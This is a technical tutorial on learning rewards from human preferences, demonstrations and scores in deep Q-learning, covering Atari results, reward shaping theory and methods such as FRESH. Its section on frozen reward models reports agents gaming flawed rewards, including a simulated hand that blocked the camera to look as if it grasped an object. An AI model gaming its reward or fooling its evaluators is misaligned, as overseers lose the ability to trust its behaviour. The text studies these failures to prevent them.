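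Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it multiplies all the Q-values the network has to learn. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 0.05 per step gives a Q-value of 5, while a reward of 1 per step gives 100. Training settings that work at one scale may fail at the other.

The scale also affects how strongly the demonstrations influence the agent, and larger rewards can outweigh them. The large-margin loss pushes the Q-value of the expert's action to be at least 1 higher than that of any other action. That margin equals the reward from 20 steps at 0.05 per step, but from only one step at 1 per step.

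Every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found 0.05 by trial and error and considered it important for stable training.

Hester and colleagues had access to the game's reward, so they could compress it with a logarithm instead. A reward of 25,000 became 10.1 and a reward of 10 became 2.4, so the agent could still tell a large reward from a small one. Comparisons often lose this information, because a person who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10.

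### Results on nine games

In most runs, a simulated trainer answered the queries by choosing the clip that had earned more game reward. The table compares game scores from these runs with scores that Hester and colleagues got from the same recordings, using either imitation alone or demonstrations combined with the game's own reward. All the learned-reward results use the full 6,800 labels. A dash means that Ibarz and colleagues give no figure.

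| Game | Imitation alone | Learned reward, no demonstrations | Learned reward, demonstrations and automatic labels | Game reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 5,903 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 576 | – | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
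| Private Eye | 43,048 | – | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which preferences improved on imitation. They report seven in the abstract but exclude only Private Eye in the results section, which makes eight of the nine games. The difference probably comes from the number of labels, since in the discussion they give seven as the count for about 1,000 comparisons. Preferences helped under every condition in six games. In the table, which includes results with automatic labels, preferences beat imitation in all nine games, but the imitation scores come from separate runs.

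In Private Eye, adding preferences without automatic labels made the agent play much worse. Points are rare in this game, so most pairs of clips contain none and the simulated trainer rates them equal, which leaves the reward model little to learn from. Training on its predictions probably led the agent away from demonstrations that already worked well. Automatic labels gave the model many examples of good play, and they also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

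Demonstrations mattered most in games that are hard to explore. The agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without them. In Q*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. In Enduro, however, demonstrations limited the agent's performance. The expert averaged only 641 points, but the recordings stayed in the buffer and the large-margin loss kept training the agent to prefer the expert's actions. Gradually removing that loss improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

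The low scores in Seaquest show a drawback of hiding the ends of episodes. The player controls a submarine that must surface to survive, but the agent never learned to do so. The simulated trainer penalised the end of each game, but the penalty was too small to outweigh the reward for spending the extra time shooting enemies.

### How much human time demonstrations save

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours and 3,400 take four and a half. Recording the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. On scores rescaled to make games comparable, agents trained with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons did better on their worst game than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone did on their median game.

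The estimate doesn't hold for every game, as Enduro shows, and it leaves out the time the expert needed to learn to play. One NIPS reviewer of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) asked whether annotators should have spent their time recording more demonstrations instead of comparing clips. The experiments didn't test this directly, but agents trained on half the recordings did about as well as agents trained on all of them, so more recordings of the same kind would probably have added little.

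### When people gave the labels

The same reviewer worried that the simulated trainer was just helping the agent reconstruct the game's reward. Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments with labels from human contractors, which produced better results than simulated labels only in Beamrider. Results were similar in most games, but human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each setting had only one run with human labels, compared with three with simulated labels.

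The contractors had instructions to judge only the visible outcome, but they also rewarded behaviour that looked promising. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and this trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

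Christiano and colleagues found that an agent trained on people's labels played Enduro better than one trained on the game's own reward, because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking other cars. The game gave no reward until the agent had passed one, which rarely happened by chance.

Ordinary mistakes explain some of the remaining difference. The contractors mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at these rates to the simulated labels, performance dropped little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few pairs are informative and each wrong label probably does more damage.

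### How agents exploited a fixed reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested the learned rewards by freezing the reward model from the most successful run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward from a flawed signal without doing what the designers intended.

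*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes what happened in these games, and in Pong in the earlier work by Christiano and colleagues:

- **Hero.** The agent fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. The reward model paid for near misses as if they were hits. A person who compared a miss with a hit could correct this.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** The agent moved as if to take a key but didn't take it. The reward model gave the reward too early, during the approach. Comparing a failed approach with a successful one would show that the approach alone was not enough.
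- **Private Eye.** The agent repeated actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but did not. Here the useful comparison is between an apparent capture and a real one.
- **Pong.** When people's labels were replaced by simulated ones collected only at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept the ball in play in endless volleys, earning predicted reward while its game score stood still. Later comparisons could include these volleys and favour clips in which the agent scored.

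A model trained on whole clips can easily reward the agent too early. If every clip of the agent taking the key also shows the approach, the answers don't show which part led to the preference. In the corridor, suppose the model gives 0.8 for reaching cell 4 and 0.2 for entering cell 3. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 3 can get 0.8 by finishing, or 0.2 × 4.74 = 0.95 by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The agent therefore never finishes, even though the two rewards add up to the correct total for a successful walk.

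Labelling during training can repair these errors because the exploit soon appears in the clips the annotator sees. If the exploit takes up a tenth of the agent's play, about one in five random pairs of clips will contain it. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance when they kept labelling, especially with noisy labels, but reward hacking persisted only when they stopped.

The correction can still be slow. Human annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, and late in training they received only a few pairs per cycle. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also points out that this kind of feedback arrives only after the behaviour has occurred. That is harmless in an Atari game but may be unacceptable for a physical robot. Outside a benchmark, there is no true score to compare with the predicted reward, so someone has to notice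 the problem by watching the agent.

Continued labelling doesn't help when the behaviour fools the person too. In another case on the list, from Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera angle could have strengthened the error.

### Preference-trained Q-functions since 2025

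DQNs still learn from reward models trained on comparisons, though the labels may no longer come from people. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, a language model compares pieces of traffic-control behaviour. The agent starts with an arbitrary substitute reward, which gives it enough experience for the first comparisons without demonstrations.

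Other recent methods change what the comparisons train. If one clip shows a step right from cell 2 of the corridor and another shows a step left from cell 1, neither earns environment reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula applied to that reward predicts an even split. But a person who knows where the goal is will prefer the step right. To fit that answer, a reward model has to reward progress, which can create the loop described above.

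Applying the formula to Q-values avoids this difficulty. The step right is worth 0.9 and the step left 0.656, so the formula gives a 0.56 probability that a person prefers the step right, without any added reward. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in its Dual-Feedback Actor, which learns from rewards and comparisons through a single loss. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the best achievable Q-values, the method has the same solution as soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour. In experiments, the Dual-Feedback Actor matched or exceeded soft actor-critic, outperformed methods with a separate reward model, and trained more smoothly.

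*RoDiF* (2026) also does without a reward model and uses human preferences to adjust a robot's policy directly. This avoids the changing reward that makes Q-values stale, but leaves no way to score new, unlabelled experience. The Dual-Feedback Actor still needs testing on larger tasks and with real people, whose preferences may not follow the formula its theoretical result depends on.

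## Adding human reward to environment reward

When a task already has a reward function, a designer can keep it and add human reward to it. People's scores then guide the agent before it has found any environment reward, and the environment reward still counts once it has. The agent trains on r' = r + βĤ(s,a), so the TD target becomes

y = r + βĤ(s,a) + γ max_a' Q(s',a')

The network, the loss and the replay buffer stay the same. Knox and Stone describe an early version by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen received each raw human score on top of the environment reward. A raw score affects only the step that the person scored, whereas a feedback model can predict a score for every step, including those nobody watched.

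For any fixed policy, the new Q-value is the old one plus β times the discounted sum of all predicted future scores. The agent therefore still tries to accumulate praise, as it did when it trained on scores alone. The only difference is that it now weighs that praise against the environment reward.

### When the bonus outweighs the goal

Suppose a person's scores add b to the reward for each step right in the corridor and nothing for each step left. From cell 3, finishing is worth 1 + b, and moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2 is worth 4.74b. The agent therefore prefers the loop when b is above about 0.27.

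Smaller bonuses also change the values. The table shows how much more a step right is worth than a step left.

| Cell | No bonus | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.048 | −0.121 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.077 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.185 |

With b = 0.2, the best policy still reaches the goal, and the margin in cell 0 almost doubles. But the margin in cell 3 falls by three quarters, so a much smaller error in the estimates can turn the agent back just before the goal. The agent loses little by moving back because it can still collect praise on the way to the goal, which makes cell 0 now worth 1.42 and cell 3 only 1.2.

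The limit of 0.27 also applies only to an agent that has finished learning. Suppose a table-based agent starts with α = 1, b = 0.2 and all estimates at zero. Its first step right from cell 0 raises the estimate for that step to 0.2. If it then tries left in cell 1, the update sets that step's estimate to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is higher than the zero estimate for the untried step right. The agent then moves back and forth between the two cells until a random move takes it further along the corridor.

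### Choosing β and fading it out

For a goal worth G, the largest safe bonus in the corridor is

b = G (1 − γ²) / (γ² + γ − 1)

With γ = 0.99, a common choice for Atari, this is only 0.02G. A designer who looks only at the size of the scores can easily exceed it.

Mistakes in the feedback model lower the limit further. Suppose the model wrongly predicts praise for walking into the wall in cell 0, and nothing elsewhere. The agent can collect b at every step by staying there, which is worth 10b at γ = 0.9, while walking to the goal is worth 0.729. Any b above 0.073 keeps it at the wall. The safe weight depends on which loop yields the most bonus, and the designer usually doesn't know that in advance. A very small β avoids the danger, but the bonus may then be too small to distinguish from the network's estimation errors.

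The usual compromise is to start with a large weight on the human reward and gradually reduce it. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 at the end of every episode, and in Mountain Car the combined reward did better than the reinforcement learner alone. On this schedule, a bonus that starts at 1 in the corridor takes 66 episodes to fall below the limit for γ = 0.9 and 193 for γ = 0.99. But an agent caught in a loop never reaches the end of its episode, so either episodes need a time limit or the weight needs to shrink with every step.

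Fading removes the bias from the Q-values only in the limit as β approaches zero, and the Q-values lag behind β. Suppose the agent has learned to shuttle between cells 2 and 3 with b = 0.3 and has never entered cell 4. It values the step left from cell 3 at 1.42 and the step right at zero. If the designer now sets β to zero, each further update with α = 1 multiplies the loop's Q-values by 0.9. They never reach zero, so the agent keeps shuttling until it steps right by chance.

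In a DQN, the target network delays the correction further, as it does when a reward model changes. The program should also store only the environment reward r and add the current human-reward bonus βĤ to each batch, so that it doesn't train on bonuses computed with an old weight.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

In a well-known failure of added rewards, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

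Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s' is

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

F adds reward when the agent moves to a state with higher potential Φ and subtracts it when the agent moves back to a lower one. The theorem states that adding F to the environment reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any Φ.

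The proof adds up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state, which removes the term. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), whichever path the agent took. Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The best achievable values become Q∗(s,a) − Φ(s), and subtracting the same number from every action's value in a state doesn't change which action has the highest value.

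In the corridor, let the potential of cells 0 to 3 be b times the cell's number, and let cell 4 have potential zero because it ends the episode. A step left from cell 3 now costs 3b − 0.9 × 2b = 1.2b, and the step right from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 3b − 2b = 0.7b. Shuttling is worth

(−1.2b + 0.9 × 0.7b) / (1 − 0.81) = −3b

while finishing is worth 1 − 3b. Finishing is better by exactly 1 for every b, large or small, as it was without any bonus.

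The potential must be zero in final states. Suppose a pit beside cell 0 ends the episode without reward, and the designer gives the pit a potential of p and cell 0 a potential of zero. Falling in then earns 0.9p and walking to the goal earns 0.729, so the agent chooses the pit when p is above 0.81. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that when a network learns the potential, the program must explicitly set it to zero in final states, because training does not ensure this.

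Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus on transitions does not have this form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore be sure a bonus is safe only if it has this form. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks, as b = 0.2 is in the corridor.

### What a potential does for learning

Whether learning is faster depends on how closely Φ matches the true value of each state, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a speedup. If the potentials in the corridor equal the best values (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1), every step right has a total reward of zero and every step left has a negative one: −0.19 from cell 3 and −0.073 from cell 0. These are the margins in the first column of the table above. The agent receives the full loss from a mistake one step after making it, so it doesn't have to wait for the goal's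 reward to travel back.

Good approximations are sometimes easy to find. In one of the original grid-world tests, the agent lost a point per step and each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of steps remaining, and the potential was the negative of that number.

Wiewiora (2003) showed that a table-based learner that receives the potential-based bonus and starts with all estimates at zero makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus and starts with its estimates at Φ(s). The two behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate, which experience gradually overwrites.

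This equivalence doesn't fully carry over to a DQN, because an update to one state changes the network's output for others. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the whole potential changed how well deep agents learned, though in theory it doesn't change which policy is best. One likely reason is that a higher potential lowers all the true values, so a network whose outputs start near zero overrates actions it hasn't tried and explores more.

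Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives when people keep revising the potential, provided the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent reaches it, γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s). A replay buffer can break this pairing if the program updates Φ(s') in a stored transition but keeps the old Φ(s), because the terms then no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recalculating both terms with the latest potential, but recommends no universal remedy. Recalculating both terms keeps the bonuses in a form that preserves the guarantee at every moment, although the agent faces a slightly different learning problem after each revision.

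### Why scores on actions are not a potential

A potential describes how promising a situation is, whereas a score describes whether an action was correct, so the two can carry quite different information. In the corridor, a person gives every step to the right the same score, wherever the agent stands.

No potential reproduces these scores. To give a reward of b for the step from cell 2 to cell 3 and nothing for the step back, the potentials would have to be −5.26b in cell 2 and −4.74b in cell 3. The final step into cell 4, where the potential is zero, would then give 4.74b instead of b, which equals what the agent could have earned by staying in the loop. A person who presses +1 for each good move doesn't provide this offsetting reward at the end, as a potential always does.

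Knox and Stone tried to derive a potential from people's scores anyway, using the highest predicted score in each state, φ(s) = max_a Ĥ(s,a). It was the least influential of their eight ways of combining the two signals. In the corridor, for example, the highest predicted score is 1 in every cell, so differences in potential don't help the agent choose a direction. Knox and Stone concluded that human scores mostly rank the actions within a state and contain little information about the relative value of states. They also noted that their trainers might have adapted to an agent that ignored such information.

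One way round this is to ask people instead how promising a situation looks, since that judgement could serve directly as a potential. Bahrpeyma mentions a similar 2026 method, in which a vision-language model compares stretches of behaviour and its answers update a potential instead of a reward.

### Potentials over states and actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to actions in 2003. In what they called look-ahead advice, the bonus depends on the current action a and the next action a':

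F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

A designer can now express a preference for stepping right by setting Φ(s,right) = b and Φ(s,left) = 0. The bonuses cancel as before except for −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. The agent learns Q∗(s,a) − Φ(s,a) and has to add Φ(s,a) back whenever it compares actions.

If the agent skips this step, the advice can have the opposite of its intended effect. In cell 3, the learned value of stepping right is 1 − b, while that of stepping left is still 0.81. If b is above 0.19, an agent that picks the action with the higher learned value would step left because the designer recommended stepping right. Adding the potential back restores the value of stepping right to 1, which is higher than 0.81.

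Look-back advice uses the previous action instead:

F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(s_prev, a_prev)/γ

Here the leftover depends only on what the agent has already done, so it is the same for every available action. However, the reward now depends on more than the current transition. Wiewiora and colleagues also developed the theory only for look-ahead advice. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends both forms to deep networks and continuous actions, for single agents and for teams.

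Neither form lets people directly state the bonus they have in mind. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states. If the action has a potential of 1 in both states, the difference is zero without discounting, and the encouragement disappears. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, a step right followed by another earns 0.9b − b = −0.1b, so the agent receives a small penalty for doing what the expert recommends.

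### An attempt to make any bonus safe

Harutyunyan and colleagues set out to find a potential whose differences would equal whatever bonus the expert chose. Writing H for that bonus, they had the agent learn a second value function, Φ(s,a), from the negated bonus −H, alongside its ordinary Q-values. Once Φ is accurate for the current policy, it satisfies

Φ(s,a) = −H(s,a) + γE[Φ(s',a')]

Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s',a')] − Φ(s,a) = H(s,a), so the potential-based bonus equals the expert's bonus on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent could choose the action with the highest learned value, because the leftover term would be the initial potential, Φ₀(s,a), which is zero.

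These two conclusions contradict each other. If the bonus the agent receives equals H on average, the agent is maximising the plain sum r + H. In the corridor, for example, when an agent shuttles between cells 2 and 3, the second value function settles at −5.26b for stepping right from cell 2 and −4.74b for stepping left from cell 3. The bonus for the step right is then 0.9 × (−4.74b) + 5.26b = b, and the bonus for the step left is 0.9 × (−5.26b) + 4.74b = 0. These are the expert's original bonuses, so the agent has the same incentive to loop as before.

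Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the error in the proof. For an action at time t, the cancellation starts at t and leaves −Φ_t(s,a), the potential at that time. The original proof used Φ₀ for every action, which is correct only for the first action of training. It then replaced Φ₀ with zero, which dropped a term that grows as the agent learns. In the corridor, adding the current potential back gives the correct values of 4.74b − 4.74b = 0 for shuttling and 1 + b − b = 1 for finishing.

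Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw using a two-by-two grid and an expert who rewarded every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method failed to settle on the shortest route, even with much more random exploration. Agents that added the current potential back found it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had seen no such failure because their experts gave good advice. In a 20-by-20 grid, the bonus encouraged moves right and down, towards the goal. Agents that received the plain sum got worse over 100 episodes as they discovered a loop, while agents using the learned potential improved faster than those without advice. The learned potential had probably not settled by then. While it is still changing, it is most negative for encouraged moves the agent has made often, so following one with something new brings a large bonus. This discourages loops early in training,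 but the effect fades as the potential becomes accurate.

They also tested a task in which an agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps, with a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of training, over 50 runs.

| Extra reward | Each method's best γ | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
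| Plain sum | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Bonus used directly as Φ(s,a) | 8,618 | 80 |
| State potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Learned potential | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The plain sum does well here because an agent that keeps collecting praise also keeps the pole up, which is the goal. The potential based on the angle did slightly better at its best setting, but it needed exact measurements and performed worse than no bonus at γ = 0.8. The guarantee that such a potential leaves the best policy unchanged evidently doesn't prevent an agent from learning badly in a limited time.

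### Why the correction slows learning

The corrected method leaves the best policy unchanged but loses the benefit of the advice. In the small grid, agents that added the current potential back learned more slowly with a good expert than agents with no expert.

For example, suppose the agent in the corridor steps right from cell 0 for the first time and the expert gives a bonus of b. All potentials are still zero, so the potential-based bonus for this step is zero and the Q-value doesn't change. The second value function, with a learning rate of 0.2, then falls to −0.2b. When the agent next chooses an action in cell 0, the corrected value is −0.2b for stepping right and 0 for stepping left, which it hasn't tried, so the agent avoids the action the expert rewarded.

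Behboudian and colleagues stopped changing the reward and used the advice only to influence which action the agent chooses. Bahrpeyma also argues that advice about actions is sound only if it changes how the agent selects them, not the reward.

Researchers working on curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, have found other corrections that might suit human reward. Bahrpeyma describes one that subtracts every bonus from the agent's reward before the episode ends. If the agent receives 0.2 for a step right in the corridor, the method subtracts 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.2. The bonuses and subtractions therefore total zero on every path. A newer method, ADOPS, estimates the values of environment reward and bonus separately, and adjusts the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better. Unlike earlier corrections, it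 preserved the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge. However, its adjustments rely on the agent's value estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when people's help is most useful.

### FRESH: adding labels to a double DQN

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses the plain sum of human and environment reward to train a double DQN that plays Atari games. A person watches recordings from the agent's replay buffer, which can be played more slowly than the game, and marks individual actions and states as good or bad. The person can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. Unlike Deep TAMER, *FRESH* doesn't have to estimate which moment the person meant, because each label belongs to a particular frame.

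Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent plays 100 games at random. The person labels the recordings, starting with the highest-scoring ones, until there are 500 labels for Bowling or 5,000 for Skiing.
2. A feedback network learns to predict the labels. Its shared layers have the same design as a DQN's image-processing layers and feed 20 separate output networks, called heads. Ten heads predict which action is best, and ten predict whether a state is good. Each head trains on a different random part of the labels.
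3. The double DQN trains on the environment reward plus bonuses from the feedback network.
4. Every 30 games the person labels new recordings. After 300 new labels, the feedback network trains again on all of them.

An action head outputs the probability that each action is the best. For a good label on action a, the loss is −log f(a), and for a bad label it is −log(1 − f(a)). In Bowling, which has four actions, a head with no information gives each a probability of 0.25. A good label then produces a loss of 1.39 and a bad one only 0.29, because ruling out one of four actions gives much less information than identifying the best one.

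The total reward is

r' = r + 0.2 r_a + 0.1 r_s

where r_a is 1 if the agent took the action that the heads on average consider best, and r_s is 1 if it reached a state they consider good. Otherwise these terms are zero. They are also zero when the heads disagree too much, because a network gives some answer for every screen, including screens unlike any that the person has labelled. Heads trained on different labels tend to agree on familiar screens and to diverge on unfamiliar ones.

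For actions, the program measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the action numbers that the heads choose, and it gives the bonus only if this is below 1. The result therefore depends on how the actions are numbered, which is arbitrary. If five heads choose action 1 and five choose action 2, the standard deviation is 0.53 and the prediction counts. If they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, it is 1.58 and the program rejects the prediction, although the heads are just as divided. Counting how many heads agree would avoid this problem.

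### Loops in FRESH

FRESH does not guarantee that the best policy for the summed reward is also the best policy for the game. Xiao and colleagues kept the weights constant throughout training because they found no need to fade them. The program clips the environment reward to at most 1 per step, as earlier DQNs did. An agent that collects both bonuses earns 0.3 per step, so in four steps it earns more from them than the game can give in one step.

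The bonuses add to the risk because r_a and r_s are never negative. People marked about five actions or states as bad for each one they marked as good, perhaps because much of what they saw was random play. The bad labels help the feedback network find better actions, but the agent isn't penalized for taking a bad one. Such penalties would keep it from making a net gain in reward by repeating a loop.

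Xiao and colleagues ran into loops early in training, when the feedback network had been trained on few kinds of situation. They added a penalty that cancels the bonus whenever two consecutive screens are nearly identical, which suggests that the agent is stuck. This worked in their experiments, but it detects only an agent that stands still. In the corridor, an agent shuttling between cells 2 and 3 changes its position with every move and would never trigger the penalty. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a potential-based bonus would solve the problem and suggest converting the feedback network's output into one.

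### Results in Bowling and Skiing

In both games, a reinforcement learner gets information it needs only after a delay. Bowling awards the points for knocking down all the pins at once only at the end of the next turn, and Skiing shows how many gates counted only when the run is over. Xiao and colleagues trained five agents per game, each with different human feedback and different starting weights.

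In Bowling, the agents averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert. The best published result for double DQN was 70.5, and Deep TAMER had reached about 180. In Skiing, the agents averaged −4,400, about the same as a human expert and better than a player that simply followed the feedback network's preferred actions. The published reinforcement learners did poorly in both games even after more than 100 million frames.

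The gap between FRESH and double DQN is too large to attribute to chance, even with only five runs. But Deep TAMER came within seven points of FRESH after fifteen minutes of training with a person, without ever using the game's score. Most of the improvement in Bowling therefore seems to come from human judgement, with little sign that adding environment reward raised the result much further. Skiing gives better evidence for combining the two, because there the full agent beat its own feedback network.

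### Which parts of FRESH mattered

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of heads in Bowling, reusing the labels from the main experiment. Agents with a single head, which gives no way to measure disagreement, scored below the human expert on average and varied widely between runs. Ten heads gave the highest and steadiest scores, ahead of five and twenty. They suspect that a small ensemble gives poor confidence estimates and that a large one is harder to train.

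The amount of filtering also affected the scores, which were highest when the filter kept about 97% of the predictions about actions and 85% of those about states. Keeping 97% of the state predictions lowered the scores, as did keeping only 85% of the action predictions. Xiao and colleagues found these settings in the same game in which they measured the results, so another game may need different ones.

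The type of label made the clearest difference. Agents trained with action labels alone did almost as well as those trained with both kinds, and beat the human expert. Agents trained with state labels alone never reached a high score. This is a problem for the plan to convert the feedback into a potential, because there is no simple way to convert the action labels that helped. State labels fit that form naturally and could be added without changing which policy is best, but they helped the agent little in Bowling.

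## Using feedback only to choose actions

The action labels that helped most in FRESH are also the hardest to turn into a safe reward bonus. An agent can still use this human feedback to choose actions while updating its Q-values from environment reward alone.

In the corridor, using feedback only to choose actions removes the loop. The person praises every step right, and the agent follows the praise from cell 0 to cell 4. The agent gains nothing by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3, because the praise doesn't count as reward. This holds for any weight on the feedback, whereas adding a bonus of 0.3 per step to the reward was enough to keep the agent from the goal.

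### Three ways to use a feedback model

The names of the main methods come from Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. Each method uses a feedback model Ĥ and a weight β:

- Action biasing: the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a), and updates Q without Ĥ.
- Control sharing: with probability min(β, 1), the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a). Otherwise it chooses as it would without feedback.
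- Q augmentation: the agent replaces Q(s,a) with Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) everywhere, both when it chooses an action and when it updates.

Under action biasing, a large difference in Q-values can outweigh the feedback. Control sharing instead uses either the feedback model or the Q-network alone to choose each action.

Q augmentation is closely related to the look-ahead advice of the previous section. Its TD error is

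r + γ[Q(s',a') + βĤ(s',a')] − [Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)]

and the terms in Ĥ add up to γβĤ(s',a') − βĤ(s,a), which is the look-ahead bonus with βĤ as the potential. Because the agent adds βĤ back whenever it compares actions, the weight can stay constant. In action biasing and control sharing nothing cancels the feedback, so β has to shrink.

### How the bias flips a choice and wears off

Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and its poor early estimates are 0.1 for stepping right and 0.3 for stepping left. Without feedback, it would step left. The feedback model predicts a score of 1 for right and 0 for left. With β = 0.5, the totals are 0.6 for right and 0.3 for left, so the agent steps right.

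If β shrinks by 2% per episode, it falls below 0.2 after 46 episodes, and the bias is then too small to offset the difference between the two estimates. By then the agent has normally reached the goal several times and learned the correct values, 0.9 and 0.729, so it steps right without help.

Now suppose the feedback model is wrong and predicts 1 for stepping left. Even with correct Q-values, the totals are 0.9 for right and 1.229 for left, so the agent steps left. After 54 episodes, β is below 0.171, the gap between the correct Q-values, and the agent steps right. Its Q-values need no correction because the mistaken feedback never changed them. If the agent had learned from that feedback as a reward, it would still have to correct its Q-values cell by cell.

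But while β is large, the mistake makes the agent move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 until a random move takes it further. As with a fading bonus, it is therefore safer to shrink β at every step than once per episode.

Feedback used only to choose actions affects the learned values less in Q-learning than in SARSA, the algorithm Knox and Stone used. SARSA's target, r + γQ(s',a'), includes the value of the next action the agent takes. If bad feedback makes the agent turn back in cell 2, SARSA also learns a lower value for moving from cell 1 to cell 2. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action instead, so its values don't depend on the guidance as long as the agent still tries every action often enough.

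### Eight combinations on Mountain Car

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone took two feedback models from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. One model performed about as well as the typical trainer's, and the other was the best of the 19. They combined each with SARSA(λ) in eight ways and ran every combination at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run. The car loses one point per time step until it reaches the top of the hill.

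The table summarises the total reward over all 500 episodes, with low starting Q-values.

| Use of the predicted score | Result |
|---|---|
| Added to Q when choosing an action (action biasing) | Best with both feedback models |
| Chooses the action outright with a shrinking probability (control sharing) | Second best |
| Added to the environment reward | Better than the learner alone |
| Added to Q when choosing and updating (Q augmentation) | Better than the learner alone |
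| Starting values for Q | Small gain |
| Source of one extra action | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| Potential over states | Little effect |
| Extra input to the learner | Worse than the learner alone |

Only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than an agent that simply followed the best trainer's model. When Knox and Stone gave the unaided learner 1,000 episodes, it still trailed most of the combinations that had beaten it after 500.

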